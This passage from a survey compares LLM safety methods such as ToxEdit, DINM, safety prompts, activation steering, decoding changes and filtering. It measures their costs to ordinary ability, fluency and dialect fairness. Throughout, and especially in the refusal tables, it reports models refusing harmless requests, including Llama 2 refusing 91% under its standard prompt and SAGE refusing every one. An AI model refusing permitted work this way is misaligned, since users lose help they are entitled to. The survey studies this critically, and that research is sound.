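Lu and colleagues built a method called ToxEdit on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. The program copies the second feed-forward grid of one layer and trains the copy for ten steps to give a safe answer to a harmful request. The original grid *W* stays as it was, and the edited copy is *W*<sup>*</sup>.
2. When a user sends a request, a small classifier reads the model's internal signals at the last token and labels the request harmful or harmless.
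3. A router sends the signals **a** through one of the two grids:

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}W\mathbf a & \text{if the classifier finds the request harmless}\\ W^{*}\mathbf a & \text{if it finds the request harmful}\end{cases}$$

The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and placed it in the layer where it performed best, which was between layers 10 and 15 for all three models they tested. DINM needs a constraint during training to protect ordinary answers, but ToxEdit uses the router for this.

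In the table, the figure for safe answers is an average over four variations on the harmful request used in the edit. Similarity measures how closely the edited model's answers to harmless requests match the unedited model's, with 100 a perfect match. Fluency is also measured on harmless requests and falls when answers are repetitive.

| Model and edit | Safe answers | Similarity | Fluency | TriviaQA | Summaries |
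|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 33.0% | – | 7.89 | 64.8% | 25.8 |
| With DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0% | 25.2 |
| With ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7% | 26.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 43.5% | – | 7.66 | 55.2% | 22.3 |
| With DINM | 86.7% | 13.6 | 3.43 | 53.4% | 20.2 |
| With ToxEdit | 98.7% | 98.0 | 7.56 | 53.7% | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 20.6% | – | 7.41 | 59.2% | 18.9 |
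| With DINM | 74.0% | 66.2 | 6.69 | 59.6% | 18.8 |
| With ToxEdit | 98.0% | 94.6 | 7.22 | 59.4% | 17.8 |

ToxEdit answers harmless requests far better than DINM. When a user asked what food to make for his sick girlfriend, Llama 3 with DINM apologised repeatedly, while with ToxEdit it suggested chicken soup. On TriviaQA and summaries, ToxEdit did no better than DINM overall, and its summaries were worse on Llama 2 and Mistral. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models refused some of the questions.

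Similarity is only an indirect measure of over-refusal. A low score can mean a refusal, a loop or a different answer. If the unedited model already refuses a harmless request, an edited model that also refuses gets a high score. The paper doesn't give the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

The classifier accounts for nearly all the benefit. When the researchers removed it from Llama 3 and used the edited grid for every request, safety rose slightly to 99.3%, but similarity fell to 6.7, fluency to 2.47 and TriviaQA accuracy to 57.3%. The edited grid therefore damages general ability about as much as DINM's does.

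The classifier's performance depends on its training prompts. In the main experiment, the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark. With 1,000 training prompts from other sources, ToxEdit still gave safe answers to nearly all harmful requests, but similarity fell from 95 to about 65. The drop suggests that the classifier misjudged many unfamiliar harmless requests, though the score was still much better than DINM's 3.9.

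ToxEdit is also more complicated than ordinary weight editing, because anyone who downloads the model has to run the classifier and router with it. They could restore the unedited model by switching these off.

### Prompts, steering and token choice

Si and colleagues compared methods that require no training on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They didn't test weight edits or repeated rewriting, so their results don't show how those methods compare with the ones they tested.

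Some methods change the input. A system prompt is a standing instruction to answer safely. Goal prioritisation adds a policy and two worked examples, and SAGE has the model judge the request before it answers. Other methods change the model's internal signals. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) pushes them in a chosen direction, such as towards refusal, while spectral editing (SEA) uses good and bad examples to decide which parts of the signals to strengthen or suppress. The remaining methods change how the model chooses tokens. DoLA compares the predictions of earlier and later layers, and ROSE makes tokens less likely if the model would favour them when told to behave badly.

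The results for Mistral are the most useful for comparing costs:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Judged answers, out of 10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| System prompt | 90.0% | 23% | 7.8 | 52.1% |
| Goal prioritisation | 99.0% | 38% | 8.9 | 32.8% |
| SAGE | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 26.1% |
| CAA, towards refusal | 75.0% | 19% | 5.6 | 55.6% |
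| SEA, for truthfulness | 67.0% | 7% | 7.9 | 55.7% |
| SEA, against bias | 51.0% | 4% | 5.1 | 56.5% |
| DoLA, upper layers | 70.0% | 5% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| ROSE | 82.5% | 12% | 7.2 | 52.4% |

The prompts improved safety most, but they also lowered MMLU accuracy and made the models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. Si and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. This may exaggerate the rate for SAGE, which makes the model discuss safety before it answers.

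A system prompt can make an older, already cautious model almost unusable. Llama 2 refused 40% of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 91% with its standard one. The largest Llama 3.1 model refused none of them without the prompt and only 3% with it, but its MMLU score still fell from 63.8% to 55.7%.

Steering the internal signals harmed the answers more. A version of CAA meant to make models more truthful cut Mistral's judged score to 1.7, and SEA's effects varied greatly between models. DoLA had little effect, good or bad. ROSE improved safety on Mistral but reduced the share of harmful requests that both Llama 3.1 models refused.

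A longer prompt doesn't always make answers slower. Goal prioritisation adds about 800 tokens of input, but on Llama 2 it reduced the average time per answer from 8.6 seconds to 8.2 because the answers were shorter. DoLA took about 10 seconds and SEA between 10 and 13. ROSE took 19 because the model makes two sets of predictions for every token.

Combining methods didn't remove the trade-offs. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations on Llama 2 and judged the best to be the system prompt, SEA for truthfulness and DoLA together. But that combination refused 83% of the harmless requests, more than twice the original rate, so it is hard to recommend for anything used by the public.

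### Whose language suffers

An average score can also hide a loss that falls mainly on one group of users. Research from 2021 found that making language models less toxic made them worse at handling text by and about minority groups. One likely reason is that toxicity detection tools misclassify dialect as abuse, as Perspective did with African American English. A filter that relies on such a tool deletes harmless text in the dialect, and preference training can teach a model to avoid the dialect.

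*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies showing that filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training sets. The dialect is less common in writing than in speech, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the filters removed. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during preference training, are about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and tend to steer conversations away from it.

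Recent work on finished models doesn't isolate the effect of detoxification. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT kept fewer features of users' English when replying to less privileged varieties than when replying to standard American or British English. The cause could be safety training or a shortage of the less privileged varieties in the original data.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), the closest thing to a recent retest, suggests the opposite. It compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards, using questions in African American English. Accuracy barely differed. But models tend to give simpler explanations to people who write in the dialect, and the uncensored version's explanations were even simpler than the ordinary version's, with readability scores 11% higher. The paper concludes that safeguards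 reduce the disparity. However, an uncensored model might write more simply for everyone, so a convincing test would also compare the two versions on the same questions in standard English.

Safety prompts can also lower accuracy on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes. Goal prioritisation lowered Mistral's accuracy from 86.7% to 47.0% and that of the largest Llama 3.1 model from 94.8% to 65.5%. Some of this may be a general loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, since MMLU scores fell too.

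Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 work with the newer correctors and weight edits. If a user writes a threatening note to his neighbour in African American English, a corrector might remove the threat but also turn the rest of the note into standard English, and the toxicity score would still improve.

### Damage that benchmarks miss

After editing with DINM, Llama 3 lost less than two points on TriviaQA, but its answers to harmless requests became far worse. A developer who checked only the TriviaQA score would have concluded that the edit did little harm.

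In an even clearer case, Si and colleagues applied SEA for truthfulness to the largest Llama 3.1 model, and its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 61.7% while the judged quality of its answers fell from 9.0 to 1.0. When they applied SEA against bias, MMLU accuracy rose to 72.2% while judged quality fell to 1.8. Researchers can grade a multiple-choice test such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option, so a model can do well on it even if it can't write a readable sentence.

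The grading method also explains why some models tested by Li, Liu and colleagues seemed to become safer after 100 edits, when they had actually stopped distinguishing between statements. The researchers had models write out their answers to MMLU, so those that produced no text scored 0%. For ToxiGen, which asks whether statements are hateful, they compared probabilities instead. Many of the ruined models scored either 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave every statement the same label.

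The unedited Llama 2 scored only 42.8% on ToxiGen, so this test is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a few dozen edits compromise safety. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is somewhat better evidence, because the chat version of Llama 2 fell from 30.2% to 25.0% after 50 ROME edits.

A benchmark can't show much damage if the model was already guessing. In Si and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 23.7% on MMLU before they applied any method, so its score could hardly fall further. Li, Liu and colleagues got 45.2% from the same model by putting five worked examples in the prompt.

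Safety classifiers often rate nonsense as safe, but other scoring methods can wrongly count it as unsafe. Si and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, so a model that produced nonsense looked dangerous in their tests.

Reading the model's answers to open questions is slower but reveals more. Epifano had a judge score answers to 200 new medical questions and found a 26.1-point gap between correcting half of the bad training examples and deleting them. Judges have biases, but they can at least tell whether the model answered the question.

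### The costs side by side

The studies behind this table used different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for safety prompts, steering and token choice are for Mistral 7B, except the times, which are for Llama 2 7B. A dash means the studies discussed here include no comparable measurement.

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Over-refusal | Natural and inclusive language | Time and computing |
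|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored corrections | – | Rose from 6.0% to 23.4% when Qwen3-4B looked up safety rules without extra training | – | A search and a longer prompt |
| Separate corrector | No average loss with Aligner, but some answers became less helpful | – | – | A second model runs after the draft |
| DINM, one edit | TriviaQA between 1.9 points lower and 0.4 higher | Refuses harmless requests, but no comparable rate | Severe repetition on Llama 2 and Llama 3; dialect – | A short edit and a sentence added to each prompt |
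| ToxEdit | TriviaQA between 2.1 points lower and 0.2 higher | – | Fluency close to the original; dialect – | A small classifier and a second grid |
| Repeated factual edits | From almost no loss after 1,000 edits to total loss after one | – | Empty or random text after too many edits; dialect – | About 2 to 40 minutes per 100 edits |
| Safety prompts | MMLU 4 to 30 points lower | Rose from 9% to between 23% and 100% | BBQ 10 to 40 points lower; dialect – | From 8% faster to 11% slower |
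| Steering internal signals | MMLU unchanged or slightly higher, but judged answers fell from 8.2 to between 1.7 and 7.9 | Between 4% and 19%, from 9% | BBQ from 18 points lower to 3 higher; dialect – | From 7% faster to 52% slower |
| Changing token choice | Almost no loss with DoLA, a modest loss with ROSE | Between 5% and 12%, from 9% | BBQ unchanged with DoLA, 19 points lower with ROSE; dialect – | 20% slower with DoLA, 124% with ROSE |
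| Data filtering | Little loss outside the removed subject | – | Removes a disproportionate amount of minority text; effect on answers – | 0.83% of training computing in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Output filter | No change to answers it allows | 0.05% of real queries flagged at Anthropic, some of them harmful | – | Roughly 1% more computing at Anthropic |
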